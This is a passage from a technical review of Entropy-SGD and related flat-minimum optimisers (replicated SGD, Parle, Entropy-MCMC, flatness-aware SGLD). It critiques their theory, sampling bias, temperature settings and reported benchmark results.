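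The assumption rules out the near-zero eigenvalues that make up most of the spectrum in real networks. When λ is close to zero, the divisor is close to 1 and smoothing changes almost nothing. When λ is between −2γ and 0, the divisor has a magnitude below 1 and the slope gets steeper. Chaudhari and colleagues call the assumption "admittedly unrealistic", but expect the result to remain qualitatively true if the assumption fails to some extent. Another gap in the proof is that it treats (I + H/γ)⁻¹ as constant even though H changes with w.

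To get from smoothness to generalisation, they use a theorem by Hardt, Recht and Singer about uniform stability. A training algorithm is uniformly stable if replacing one training example can change the final loss on any example by at most a small amount s. The expected gap between the training loss and the loss on new data is then also at most s. For SGD with a learning rate of at most 1/t at step t, s after T steps is at most of order

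(1/N) · M^(1/(1+C)) · T^(C/(1+C)).

Writing C′ for the reduced curvature bound C/(1 + c/γ), Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that

s for Entropy-SGD ≲ (M/T)^(C − C′) · s for SGD,

which favours Entropy-SGD whenever T > M. The exponent appears to be wrong. Substituting the reduced bounds into the formula for SGD gives (C − C′)/((1 + C)(1 + C′)) instead. With C = 40, C′ = 20 and T = 10,000M, the published version makes the bound 10⁸⁰ times smaller, and direct substitution makes it only about 20% smaller. Wang and Choromanska (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models*, repeat the published exponent and the eigenvalue assumption without the warning that the assumption is unrealistic.

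Even a correct version would compare two upper bounds, not the actual errors. It would also require learning rates of at most 1/t, far below those in the experiments.

Dziugaite and Roy object in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound* (2017) that the analysis leaves out the thermal noise. The theorem uses β = 1, but the inner loop runs at β = 2/ε². Since ∇F is proportional to β, they estimate that the bound on its length should be 10⁶ to 10⁸ times larger, and conclude that local entropy is no smoother than the original loss.

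Much of that factor is only a matter of scale. The algorithm follows f_γ, in which F is divided by β, and ∇f_γ is an average of ordinary gradients, so it never exceeds M at any temperature. The objection is stronger for the curvature. Differentiating the gradient identity once more gives the Hessian of the smoothed loss,

∇²f_γ(w) = γI − βγ² Cov(w′),

where Cov(w′) is the covariance matrix of the local Gibbs distribution. Because of the second term, downward curvature can grow with β wherever the distribution is split between two valleys. Suppose that γ = 1 and the distribution is split evenly between two narrow valleys 0.2 apart. The curvature of the smoothed loss at that point is about −9 at β = 1,000 and about −20,000 at β = 2 million, so a cold inner loop can leave sharp ridges.

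Dziugaite and Roy also report that Entropy-SGD quickly reaches zero training error on random labels, as SGD does. No network can predict random labels on new data better than chance, so the gap between training and test error is as large as it can be. Uniform stability has to hold for every dataset, including randomly labeled ones, so it cannot give a useful guarantee for Entropy-SGD at those settings.

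*On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) derives a bound for Entropy-SGD that does include the noise. Apart from constants, the expected gap after T outer updates is at most

B · M · √(hTL)/(εN),

where B is the largest possible loss. More noise makes the bound smaller, and more steps make it larger. One condition is √h ≤ ε/(20M). With h = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻³, the gradient could then never exceed about 0.00016 in length, so the bound does not apply to the original experiments either.

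Smoothness alone would not explain why Entropy-SGD should find flat minima. *Learning to Generalize Provably in Learning to Optimize* (2023) tries to explain this with a theorem that a low value of −F implies a small Hessian. For a quadratic basin at β = 1, the theorem agrees with the log-determinant penalty on curvature. At β = 2 million, the penalty is 2 million times smaller relative to the loss, so a low value of −F mostly reflects a low loss.

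## Does the short inner loop really sample?

Entropy-SGD's inner loop samples the local Gibbs distribution only in the steepest directions. In the other directions, 5 to 20 steps are too few for the chain to become independent of its starting point. The injected noise is also so weak that the chain behaves much like a short run of SGD. Entropy-SGD still trains networks that are flatter in several measurements, but local entropy at such a low temperature does not explain why.

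### How far do 20 steps get?

Take a direction with curvature λ, with the minimum at 0 and the chain starting at w. The mean of the local Gibbs distribution is γw/(λ + γ), so the correct move covers a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of the distance to the minimum. Each inner step multiplies the chain's expected distance from that mean by 1 − h(λ + γ). After L steps, the chain has on average completed a fraction

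1 − (1 − h(λ + γ))ᴸ

of the correct move. The noise averages out, so this bias is the same at every temperature. The table uses h = 0.1 and γ = 0.001, as at the end of the MNIST runs, and gives each move as a percentage of the distance to the minimum.

| Curvature λ | Correct move | Move after 5 steps | Move after 20 steps | Steps to come within 1% of the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 41% | 88% | 44 |
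| 0.1 | 99% | 4.9% | 18% | 450 |
| 0.01 | 91% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4,200 |
| 0.001 | 50% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 23,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9% | 0.005% | 0.02% | 42,000 |

The bias matters little in directions where the curvature is far below γ, because the correct mean is close to the starting point. It matters most where the curvature is well above γ but well below 1/(hL), which is 0.5 for 20 steps.

Pittorino and colleagues call the resulting estimate of the mean "rather biased", and say that giving later positions more weight partly compensates. Chaudhari and colleagues compare this weighting to burn-in, the practice of discarding a chain's early samples. But the weighting can't help much in a direction where even the last position is still near the starting point.

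A short chain behaves roughly like a converged one with a larger scope, about γ + 1/(hL). On MNIST, this effective scope stays at about 0.5 throughout training, so the scoping schedule has almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, it rises from about 0.5 to 2. With the momentum coefficient of 0.9 that Chaudhari and colleagues used for convolutional networks, 20 steps along a constant slope go about six times as far as they would without momentum, which lowers 1/(hL) to the equivalent of about 0.08. This is still far above the nominal scope on MNIST.

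### How cold is the chain?

The thermal noise ε corresponds to β = 2/ε², or 2 × 10⁸ at ε = 10⁻⁴. Chaudhari and colleagues used this setting for their CIFAR-10 network, which has about 1.6 million weights. Local entropy penalises curvature by (1/2β) Σ log(1 + λᵢ/γ). If every logarithm were 1, the whole penalty would be

1,600,000 / (2 × 200,000,000) = 0.004.

Even this is generous, because about 95% of the network's Fisher entries were at most 10⁻⁵. If the curvatures are similar to these entries, those directions add almost nothing to the penalty at γ = 0.03. Halving the curvature in the remaining 80,000 or so more sharply curved directions would lower the penalty by at most 0.00014. A wide minimum could therefore have a lower penalized loss than a sharp one only if its original loss were no more than 0.00014 higher. At ε = 10⁻³, the upper end of the published range, both limits are 100 times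 larger.

The low temperature also keeps the chain from exploring. Over 20 steps at h = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the injected noise moves each weight by about 0.00014. At the nominal temperature, a loss barrier of 10⁻⁶ would multiply the time to cross into a neighbouring valley by about e²⁰⁰, so the chain can reach a wide valley only by moving downhill.

Dziugaite and Roy showed that changing the thermal noise also changes the objective, because shrinking ε raises the density that defines local entropy to a higher power. Their bound on the objective's slope is therefore 10⁶ to 10⁸ times higher than the one from the smoothness argument. Dividing the objective by β removes most of that factor but leaves the sharpness penalty as small as computed above.

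A warmer chain can also have worse test error. Dziugaite and Roy trained a convolutional network to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. At ε = 0.01, which makes the penalty 10,000 times stronger than at 10⁻⁴, the network's test error was still worse than with SGD. They also tried β = √N, or ε ≈ 0.09, with noise in the outer loop as well, and the test error was about 2%. The original experiments probably used a very small ε because it trained well.

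### What is left without the noise?

Pittorino and colleagues note that with ε = 0, Entropy-SGD approximately computes a proximal operator, which returns the point that attains the minimum in the Moreau envelope. The method then descends a loss with no penalty for sharpness. The accuracy of the approximation depends on how close the L gradient steps get to that minimum, so the biases in the table apply here too.

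They also identify a second limit, ε = α = γ = 0, with Lookahead, a 2019 optimiser that takes several ordinary training steps and then moves the weights part of the way towards the end point. α = 0 gives this result if α is the weight of the old average. In the original algorithm, α is the weight of the new position, so it would have to be 1. With α = 0 in that algorithm, the average μ would stay at w and the network would not train.

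In the limit γ = 0, the exact gradient γ(w − ⟨w′⟩) is zero, because local entropy with an unlimited neighbourhood is the same everywhere. Pittorino and colleagues explain that the algorithm still trains because of its approximations, above all the finite number of steps. If the chain stops while its position still depends on its starting point w, that position contains information about which direction is downhill from w.

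The MNIST settings are close to this limit. At an outer step size of 1, Lookahead moves all the way to the inner loop's end point, so it is identical to SGD. It differs from SGD only once the outer step size falls, because the weights then move only part of the way to each end point, which averages out much of the inner loop's noise.

### Heat from the minibatches

Minibatch noise also heats the chain. It contributes more than the injected noise whenever the variance v of one component of the minibatch gradient satisfies

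v > ε²/h.

At h = 0.1, this requires a gradient standard deviation above about 0.0003 when ε = 10⁻⁴, or 0.003 when ε = 10⁻³. The effective inverse temperature in that direction is about 2/(ε² + hv).

Chaudhari and colleagues' Fisher estimate for the CIFAR-10 network gives a rough idea of v. They computed it from Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares, so it is roughly the gradient variance during training. For the 5% of weights with estimates above 10⁻⁵, the minibatch noise has at least 100 times the variance of the injected noise when ε = 10⁻⁴. The other 95% could lie on either side of the threshold.

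Steep directions can be much hotter still. The diffusion theory of SGD relies on a disputed approximation, that minibatches of size b produce noise with variance of about λ/b in a direction with curvature λ. If this holds, a direction with curvature 1 has an effective β of about 2,600 at b = 128. With a separate temperature for each direction, the penalty becomes (h/4b) Σ λᵢ log(1 + λᵢ/γ). If the Hessian trace is 200 and every logarithm equals 1, the penalty is about 0.04, ten times the generous estimate for the injected noise.

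This calculation is only a rough guide, because a chain heated unevenly no longer samples a Gibbs distribution of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats SGD as a Gibbs sampler, but only by replacing the noise covariance with the identity matrix or a fixed equilibrium value. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (2025) measured how far SGLD departs from equilibrium by estimating its entropy production, which is zero for a chain that looks the same whether run forwards or backwards. Small minibatches pushed SGLD into a biased steady state with persistent circulation, and the effect became negligible with large minibatches.

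### Why do the solutions still measure flatter?

Pittorino and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with L = 5 and ε = 10⁻⁴. To measure flatness, they perturbed each weight in proportion to its size and recorded how much the training error rose, averaging over 1,000 perturbations at each noise level. The error rose less for Entropy-SGD than for SGD across a wide range of noise levels.

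The training losses make it unlikely that local entropy at the nominal temperature explains why Entropy-SGD found this solution. Entropy-SGD finished with a training loss of 0.01 and SGD with 0.005. At β = 2 × 10⁸, the solution with the higher loss has the higher local entropy only if its Σ log(1 + λᵢ/γ) is lower by more than 2 million. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and therefore as many eigenvalues λᵢ, but if its spectrum resembles the earlier ones, most of these eigenvalues contribute almost nothing to the sum.

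Their experiment on a small network suggests the same thing. The network had 784 inputs and nine hidden units, and it learned to tell dresses from coats using 500 training images. It was simple enough for them to estimate local entropy with belief propagation, which approximates such integrals without sampling. Over 50 random starts, Entropy-SGD found solutions with higher local entropy than SGD did, although ε was only 10⁻⁶. That corresponds to β = 2 × 10¹², and the penalty for all 7,056 weights would be about two billionths if every logarithm were 1.

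Lau and colleagues compared the optimisers by another measure, the learning coefficient κ, which is lower where more low-loss volume surrounds a minimum. They trained a 1.9-million-weight digit classifier 80 times with each optimiser, using L = 5 for Entropy-SGD. Their estimates of κ were around 1,000 for both optimisers, but lower for Entropy-SGD.

The large inner steps are a likely reason for the flatter solutions. In the small network, the inner step size was 25 to 170 times SGD's learning rate, which raises the effective temperature of the minibatch noise accordingly. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, SGD's learning rate fell from 0.1 to 0.0008, while the inner step size stayed at 0.1. Without momentum, gradient descent with step size h is unstable in directions with curvature above 2/h. That limit stays at 20 for the inner loop but rises to 2,500 for SGD by the end of training. The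 inner loop can therefore keep escaping sharp valleys while the outer average reduces noise in the final weights. This might also explain why lowering the inner step size hurt the results.

This explanation is less clear for Lau and colleagues' result, because they gave both optimisers a learning rate of 0.01. Averaging over the inner loop could also matter. Repeating these comparisons with ε = 0 would show whether the injected noise contributes anything.

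### How well do longer chains sample?

Lau and colleagues use the same local Gibbs distribution to measure width, but at a much higher temperature, β = N/log N. For MNIST this is about 5,500, compared with 200 million for Entropy-SGD at ε = 10⁻⁴. Starting the chain at a trained minimum w\*, they estimate

κ ≈ β(⟨f(w′)⟩ − f(w\*)),

where the brackets denote the average over the chain. This turns around the earlier result that noise adds about κ/β to the loss.

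Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another with no nonlinearity in between. These networks compute only linear functions, but their minima are highly degenerate, and mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. For the larger networks, the researchers ran each chain for 50,000 steps and discarded the first 45,000. The step count exaggerates the contrast with Entropy-SGD, which takes much larger steps. For the largest networks, the step size times the number of steps was about 36, compared with 2 for Entropy-SGD's 20 inner steps of size h = 0.1.

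They advise running the chain until the loss stops rising, since even a slow rise can mean a serious underestimate. Their own comparison of SGD with Entropy-SGD used only 400 steps per chain. At those settings, directions with curvature below about 0.07 would not have settled, so the estimates of around 1,000 are probably too low. The comparison may still be fair because the settings were the same for both optimisers.

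Minibatches seem to be a smaller problem. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with a sampler that uses full gradients and an accept-or-reject test. The estimates agreed for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster. But both samplers used the same step size and starting point, so the comparison is weak evidence about errors from chains that are too short.

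Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) built a stricter benchmark in *From Global to Local*. It compares estimates with the exact coefficient at the point where the chain starts, whereas Lau and colleagues had used the lowest coefficient of any global minimum. The benchmark covers five samplers, again with 50,000 steps and the first 90% discarded. In networks with up to about 10,000 weights, SGLD's estimates were accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. In larger networks, their average was right only at step sizes where many of the chains diverged. RMSProp-SGLD, which rescales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, did best in the larger networks, although it overestimated κ at typical minima in the small ones.

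This is a problem for Entropy-SGD, because it is meant to find the most degenerate minima. Even success on the benchmark would not show that the chain samples well enough for Entropy-SGD, because the coefficient depends on the average loss along the chain, while Entropy-SGD uses the average position. A chain can estimate the average loss accurately while it is still far from equilibrium in nearly flat directions, because those directions barely affect the loss.

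The theory also doesn't explain why SGLD works as well as it does. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient can grow. The loss of a deep linear network with K layers is a polynomial of degree 2K, which breaks that limit when K > 1. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists as an open problem how much bias a constant step size causes in these estimates. Larger minibatches can remove only part of this bias because some of SGLD's error remains even with the full gradient, as *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) confirms.

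In large language models, a chain can fail without obvious warning. Hitchcock and Hoogland tried both versions of SGLD on a four-layer transformer. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned invalid numbers, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a check that exposes one such failure by repeating the chain with the same random noise but without the loss gradient. The model's loss was 1.38 before sampling. It averaged 10.56 under SGLD and 11.59 without the gradient, so the chain was mostly diffusing at random. Entropy-SGD's inner loop has the opposite problem, since it follows the gradient and hardly diffuses.

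## What does the inner loop cost, and can it be removed?

Each weight update in Entropy-SGD requires L sequential gradient evaluations, while an SGD update requires one. Later methods remove the inner loop by training several linked copies of the network, by pairing the network with a second set of weights, or by taking each gradient at a randomly perturbed point. In theory, linked copies and random perturbations still favour flat minima in the long run, but a second set of weights does not.

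### The cost of one update

The table compares these methods with SGD, SGLD and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM, a method by Foret and colleagues, takes a short step uphill and then descends using the gradient found there. The last column leaves out momentum, which adds one more weight-sized vector to most methods and two to Entropy-SGD.

| Method | Gradients per weight update | Gradients in sequence | Extra copies of the weights |
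|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SGLD | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SAM | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Entropy-SGD | L (5 to 25) | L | 2 |
| Replicated SGD, y copies | y | 1 | y |
| Entropy-MCMC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flatness-aware SGLD | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Entropy-SGD stores the inner position w′ and the running average μ as well as w. For the Penn Treebank network, which has 66 million weights, the two extra copies take about half a gigabyte at four bytes per weight. SAM stores its uphill step to undo it later. Flatness-aware SGLD also has to undo a perturbation, but it can regenerate it from the random seed instead of storing it.

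Each update takes L gradients, but the outer steps are much larger than SGD's, so training takes less than L times as much computation. The fairest measure is training time on the same hardware, which *Parle* (Chaudhari, Baldassi and colleagues, 2017) reports for L = 25 on three GPUs. Entropy-SGD took 400 minutes to train a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, a little longer than SGD's 355, and reached almost the same error (4.23%, compared with 4.29% for SGD).

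The loop becomes more wasteful as the outer step size falls. At η = 0.1, Entropy-SGD computes 20 gradients to move the weights only a tenth of the way to μ, and the next loop starts from there. Some of this computation is worthwhile because the small outer step averages out noise, but the restart also discards any progress the chain has made towards equilibrium.

More hardware speeds up the inner loop only up to a point. Each inner step starts where the previous one ended, so machines cannot run different steps at the same time. They can split each minibatch, as they can for SGD. Splitting minibatches of 128 across three GPUs was over 90% efficient for all but the smallest network, but when small minibatches are split among many machines, communication soon takes up most of the time.

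### Running both loops at once

The theory behind Entropy-SGD does not need a nested loop. In *Deep Relaxation*, Chaudhari and colleagues let both variables move continuously:

dw = −γ(w − w′) dt

dw′ = −s[∇f(w′) + γ(w′ − w)] dt + √(2s/β) dB

The number s is the speed of w′ relative to w. The proof that w follows the gradient of f_γ holds in the limit of large s. An algorithm could use one gradient per step to update both variables, without restarting the chain.

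This removes the nested loop, but w must still barely move while w′ settles, or it won't follow the right gradient. At the MNIST settings, it takes about 23,000 inner steps to come within 1% of the correct move along a direction with curvature 0.001, however the loops are arranged.

Convergence can take far longer if w′ has to cross a barrier. Chaudhari and colleagues get exponentially fast convergence only if the loss plus the quadratic penalty is convex, which requires γ to exceed the strongest downward curvature of the loss anywhere. The small digit classifier's most negative Hessian eigenvalue was −0.46, so γ would have to be above 0.46, but γ stayed around 0.001 or lower in the MNIST runs.

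### From one chain to several copies

Replicated SGD replaces the chain with y copies of the network that run side by side. Its derivation starts from the distribution exp(yF(w)), where F is local entropy and a larger y gives width more influence. If y is a whole number, one can write the yth power of the integral in exp(F) as y separate integrals, each over its own copy wᵃ. The reference point w and the copies then have the joint density

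p(w, w¹, …, wʸ) ∝ exp(−β Σₐ f(wᵃ) − (βγ/2) Σₐ ‖wᵃ − w‖²).

The next step is to integrate out w. Writing w̄ for the mean of the copies,

Σₐ ‖wᵃ − w‖² = Σₐ ‖wᵃ − w̄‖² + y‖w − w̄‖².

Only the last term contains w, and its Gaussian integral is a constant. The copies therefore follow a Gibbs distribution for the replicated loss

f_R = Σₐ f(wᵃ) + (γ/2) Σₐ ‖wᵃ − w̄‖².

Pittorino and colleagues train on this loss. Each copy's update uses its ordinary gradient plus a term, γ(wᵃ − w̄), that pulls the copy towards the mean. No step requires the normalising constant or an inner average.

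The derivation is exact, but it describes sampling at a finite temperature, and replicated SGD adds no Langevin noise. If it minimised f_R exactly, every copy would end up at the lowest point of f, however sharp, because that makes the first sum as small as possible and the second sum zero. Any preference for wide minima must come from minibatch noise or from the path the copies take. Entropy-SGD's very cold inner loop has the same problem.

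Averaging over copies also does not correct the main error of a short chain, which is its dependence on its starting position. The mean of y independent copies around a fixed reference point has 1/y the variance of a single copy, but each copy must still run long enough to lose that dependence. Replicated SGD has the advantage that its copies keep running throughout training, whereas Entropy-SGD restarts its chain at every update.

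*Deep learning with Elastic Averaging SGD* (2014) had already introduced this coupling to speed up training on several GPUs, with an elastic force that links each worker's weights to a shared centre. Replicated SGD has no separate centre. It also starts with a weak pull and strengthens it during training, so that the copies first explore and then collapse into one network. Pittorino and colleagues call this focusing, and it serves the same purpose as scoping in Entropy-SGD.

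The pull is necessary because averaging the weights of independently trained networks usually produces a poor network. Chaudhari and colleagues trained six copies of All-CNN on CIFAR-10, each with an error of about 8%. Averaging their weights gave a network with an error of 89.9%, no better than guessing. Reordering the filters to match the networks as closely as possible before averaging reduced the error to 18.7%. Part of the problem is therefore that equivalent networks can store the same filters in different orders. Copies that stay close together during training avoid this mismatch.

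### Parle

Parle combines the two approaches by running Entropy-SGD on each copy and pulling the copies together after every 25 inner steps. Like replicated SGD, it adds no Langevin noise. In the notation used here, the scope γ in the inner loops rises from 0.01 to at most 1, and the strength of the pull between copies rises from 1 to at most 10.

Communicating once every 25 steps matters mainly when machines are far apart. On the three-GPU computer, a minibatch took 528 milliseconds and an exchange between copies took only 2.8, so exchanging at every step would have added about 0.5% to the time per step.

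The table gives the final error and the time in minutes. CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Entropy-SGD and SGD split each minibatch over the same GPUs.

| Network and data | SGD | Entropy-SGD | Elastic averaging | Parle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.50% (5.6) | 0.49% (6.5) | 0.48% (5) | 0.44% (4.2) |
| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4.29% (355) | 4.23% (400) | 4.38% (289) | 3.24% (400) |
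| WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 18.85% (355) | 19.05% (400) | 21.36% (317) | 17.64% (325) |
| WRN-16-4, SVHN | 1.62% (457) | 1.64% (481) | 1.57% (429) | 1.68% (592) |

Parle's error is about one percentage point lower than SGD's on both CIFAR datasets, for a similar amount of computing. On CIFAR-10, Parle also beats the 3.89% error reported by the network's designers, which the SGD baseline did not match. On SVHN, Parle was slower than every alternative and had slightly higher error. Several baselines, including SGD on both CIFAR datasets, were run only once.

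The paper's abstract describes Parle as two to four times faster than SGD, but its total training times range from about a quarter less than SGD's on MNIST to 30% more on SVHN. In another test, with All-CNN, Parle took 75 minutes to reach an error of 5.18%, while SGD took 37 minutes to reach 6.15%. The claimed speed-up must refer to reaching a given error earlier in training. Increasing the number of copies from three to eight made the error fall faster at first but left it higher at the end.

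Parle did save time when each copy trained on only part of the data. With six copies that each had a quarter of CIFAR-10, it reached 6.08% error in 19 minutes. SGD on the full dataset took twice as long to reach about the same error, and SGD on a random quarter of the data had an error of 10.96%. The pull between copies therefore gave each copy information about images it had not trained on.

In the Parle experiments, SGD and elastic averaging reached almost zero training error, while Entropy-SGD and Parle stayed well above it. These results do not fit Chaudhari and colleagues' 2016 suggestion that wide valleys lie deeper, and they concluded from them that flat minima may lie higher. The higher training error could also mean that the runs had not finished converging. It did not by itself improve generalisation, since Entropy-SGD also had it and generalised no better than SGD.

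### Replicated SGD with the same amount of data

Pittorino and colleagues compared SGD, replicated SGD and Entropy-SGD on larger networks. They used three copies for replicated SGD and L = 5 for Entropy-SGD, and gave every method about the same number of passes over the training data. Each copy therefore took a third as many steps as SGD, so training on three devices could take about a third of the time.

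The copies usually trained separately for ten steps between pulls, and the pull grew 10,000 times stronger during training. By the end, the copies were almost identical, so the result was a single network. The table shows test errors in per cent. In the last column, each copy used as much data as SGD did, so the total computation was three times that of SGD.

| Network and data | SGD | Replicated SGD | Entropy-SGD | Replicated SGD, 3× data |
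|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmallConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 16.5 ± 0.2 | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 14.7 ± 0.3 | 14.9 ± 0.2 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 13.1 ± 0.3 | 12.4 ± 0.3 | 12.1 ± 0.3 | 11.8 ± 0.1 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 6.4 ± 0.1 | 6.2 ± 0.2 | 6.2 ± 0.1 | 5.3 ± 0.1 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 2.2 ± 0.1 | not tested | 1.8 |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 13.8 ± 0.1 | 13.5 ± 0.1 | not tested | 12.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.1 ± 0.2 | 19.5 |
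| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 45.2 ± 1.2 | 41.5 ± 0.3 | 41.7 ± 1 | 39.2 ± 0.3 |
| DenseNet-121, Tiny ImageNet | 41.4 ± 0.3 | 39.8 ± 0.2 | 38.6 ± 0.4 | 38.9 ± 0.3 |

With equal amounts of data, the largest gain was on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of the ImageNet photo collection, where both methods cut ResNet-50's error by about 3.6 points. Replicated SGD made no real difference for PyramidNet on CIFAR-10 or for EfficientNet, and the improvement for ResNet-110 was about as large as the variation between runs.

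The gains tend to be larger where the baseline was less carefully tuned. For ResNet-110, Pittorino and colleagues followed the network designers' training recipe and found almost no gain. For ResNet-18, they used a simple recipe without optimising it further, which gave an error of 13.1%, far above the roughly 5% that Li and Zhang got from SGD with the same architecture. Learning rates are another problem, because replicated SGD used twice SGD's rate on ResNet-18 and five times SGD's rate on SmallConvNet. A larger learning rate can itself lead to flatter minima, and the comparison does not include SGD at those rates.

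The last column is inconclusive because there is no SGD run with three times the data to compare it with. It does show the benefit of using spare hardware, since the three copies train in parallel and take about as long as one SGD run.

Replicated SGD's solution for ResNet-18 was also flatter than SGD's, in that random perturbations raised its training error less. Unlike Entropy-SGD, it had the same final training loss as SGD (0.005). The larger learning rate might explain these results too.

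### Entropy-MCMC

Li and Zhang keep only one copy of the network but add a second set of weights, the guide z. The two have the joint density

p(w, z) ∝ exp(−β f(w) − (βγ/2)‖w − z‖²),

and Entropy-MCMC samples from it with SGLD:

w ← w − h[g + γ(w − z)] + √(2h/β) ξ

z ← z − hγ(z − w) + √(2h/β) ξ′

Here g is a minibatch gradient at w, and ξ and ξ′ are independent Gaussian noise. The guide's update needs only a subtraction, so each step requires computing only one gradient. Batch normalisation complicates this slightly because it rescales a network's internal activations using statistics of the data. The guide never processes data during training, so it needs an extra pass to collect these statistics before it can make predictions.

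Without the noise, the second update is z ← (1 − hγ)z + hγw, so the guide is an exponential moving average of the network's past weights, and the method is elastic averaging with a single worker. This is a good description of the low-temperature runs that work best in practice. In Li and Zhang's test on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from about 82% at β = N to 95% when they lowered the temperature by a factor of 10,000. At that temperature and their preferred coupling (γ = 0.02 here), each of the guide's weights should differ from the network's by only about 0.0003 in equilibrium, so the guide samples a very small neighbourhood.

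The joint density is also the replica density with y = 1. A single copy is its own mean, so the replicated loss reduces to f and the pull disappears. This also shows why the network's weights keep their original posterior, which is Li and Zhang's first lemma. They point out that Entropy-MCMC still differs from replicated SGD with one copy, which is just SGD, because Entropy-MCMC keeps the guide as a separate variable instead of integrating it out. Keeping the guide changes the path of the weights but not their long-run distribution.

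#### Does the guide help the network escape?

Li and Zhang argue that the guide opens additional paths to flat regions. For valleys separated by a barrier, we can check this with Kramers' formula. The joint loss is f(w) + (γ/2)‖w − z‖², and its gradient is zero only where ∇f(w) = 0 and z = w. Every minimum and saddle point therefore has the same height as before, so the factor exp(βΔf) in the formula does not change.

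The other factors do not favour flat valleys either. The guide multiplies the determinants at the minimum and the saddle by the same number, which leaves their ratio unchanged. It also reduces the downward curvature at the saddle by a factor of between 1 and 2, because the network has to pull the guide across with it. At low temperatures, escape from both flat and sharp valleys therefore takes up to twice as long. If the guide favours flat valleys, the effect must arise before the weights settle in a valley, or from minibatch noise, which this calculation leaves out.

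Li and Zhang tested Entropy-MCMC on a two-dimensional mixture of a sharp Gaussian with variance 0.5 and a flat one with variance 1, each with half of the probability. Starting on the ridge between the two, SGD and SGLD went to the sharp mode, while Entropy-MCMC soon settled in the flat one. Any correct sampler must eventually spend half its time in each mode, so staying in the flat one is a sign that the run was short. In a much longer run, the network's weights visited both modes, and Li and Zhang conclude that the method favours flat modes only when computation is limited.

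This test is weak evidence even about short runs. It used 1,000 steps of size 0.005, over which the noise alone would move each coordinate by about 3.2. The starting point was only about two units from either mode, so chance could easily decide which one SGLD reached first. The paper reports results from three starting points but no repeated runs.

Li and Zhang also report that the guide stayed in the flat mode during the long run and that it had converged to its target distribution. These claims cannot both be true. With their coupling, the guide's target distribution is the same mixture with the variances raised to 1 and 1.5. This smoothing brings the peaks closer in height, but half the probability is still around the sharp mode, where the density is about 1.5 times as high as at the flat mode.

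#### Convergence with and without the nested loop

The theoretical case for removing the loop assumes that the loss is strongly convex, with every curvature between two positive numbers m and M, and that γ lies between them too. For Entropy-MCMC, Li and Zhang bound the distance to the joint distribution after K steps by

(1 − hm)ᴷ W₀ + 1.65 (M/m) √(2hd/β) + a term for minibatch noise,

where W₀ is the distance at the start. This is the known bound for SGLD with d replaced by 2d. For Entropy-SGD, they bound how far the smoothed loss remains above its minimum. The starting error shrinks by a factor of 1 − hm/(1 + M/γ) per outer update, and an error proportional to (1 + M/γ)/m remains even after infinitely many updates, because the inner chain stops after L steps.

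The nested loop's persistent error is a real disadvantage, but its slower rate is partly an artefact of the proof. Suppose the curvature of the original loss ranges from m = 1 to M = 100, and γ = 10. The proof puts the lowest curvature of the smoothed loss at m/(1 + M/γ), or 0.09. In a quadratic basin, it is m/(1 + m/γ), or 0.91, because smoothing hardly affects directions whose curvature is much smaller than γ. Smoothing also lowers the highest curvature from 100 to 9.1, so the outer loop could take steps about 11 times larger than the bound allows for.

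With exact gradients, descent on the smoothed loss would then need roughly a tenth as many updates as descent on the original loss. But each update requires L gradients, which are left out of the theorem because K is the number of outer updates only. For L = 10, the two methods therefore need about the same number of gradients.

The bound for Entropy-MCMC, in contrast, is too optimistic. Li and Zhang's second lemma states that the joint loss has curvatures between m and M, like the original loss. Their proof simplifies the joint Hessian by row reduction, which does not preserve eigenvalues. A direction with curvature λ in the original loss has two curvatures in the joint one:

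½(λ + 2γ ± √(λ² + 4γ²)).

In the example, the range becomes 0.49 to 111 instead of 1 to 100. In the worst case, it is 0.38m to 2.62M. Entropy-MCMC can therefore converge up to about 2.6 times more slowly than the theorem implies, and it can diverge at the largest step size the theorem allows. The result would hold with a smaller step size and different constants.

Li and Zhang also tested these predictions with logistic regression on handwritten 7s and 9s, where the loss is strongly convex. Entropy-MCMC converged about as fast as SGLD and faster than Entropy-SGD, which supports using a single loop in practice. But a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so neither the theorem nor the experiment addresses whether the method favors flat minima over sharp ones.

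### Flatness-aware SGLD

Bruno and colleagues need neither a loop nor a second set of weights. Flatness-aware SGLD takes each gradient at a random point near the current weights:

w ← w − h g(w + σξ′) + √(2h/β) ξ.

On average, g(w + σξ′) equals the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed loss, so this is ordinary SGLD on the smoothed loss. To a first approximation, it samples from the Gibbs distribution of

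f(w) + (σ²/2) tr H(w).

Unlike Entropy-MCMC, the method therefore shifts the long-run distribution of the network's weights towards flatter minima.

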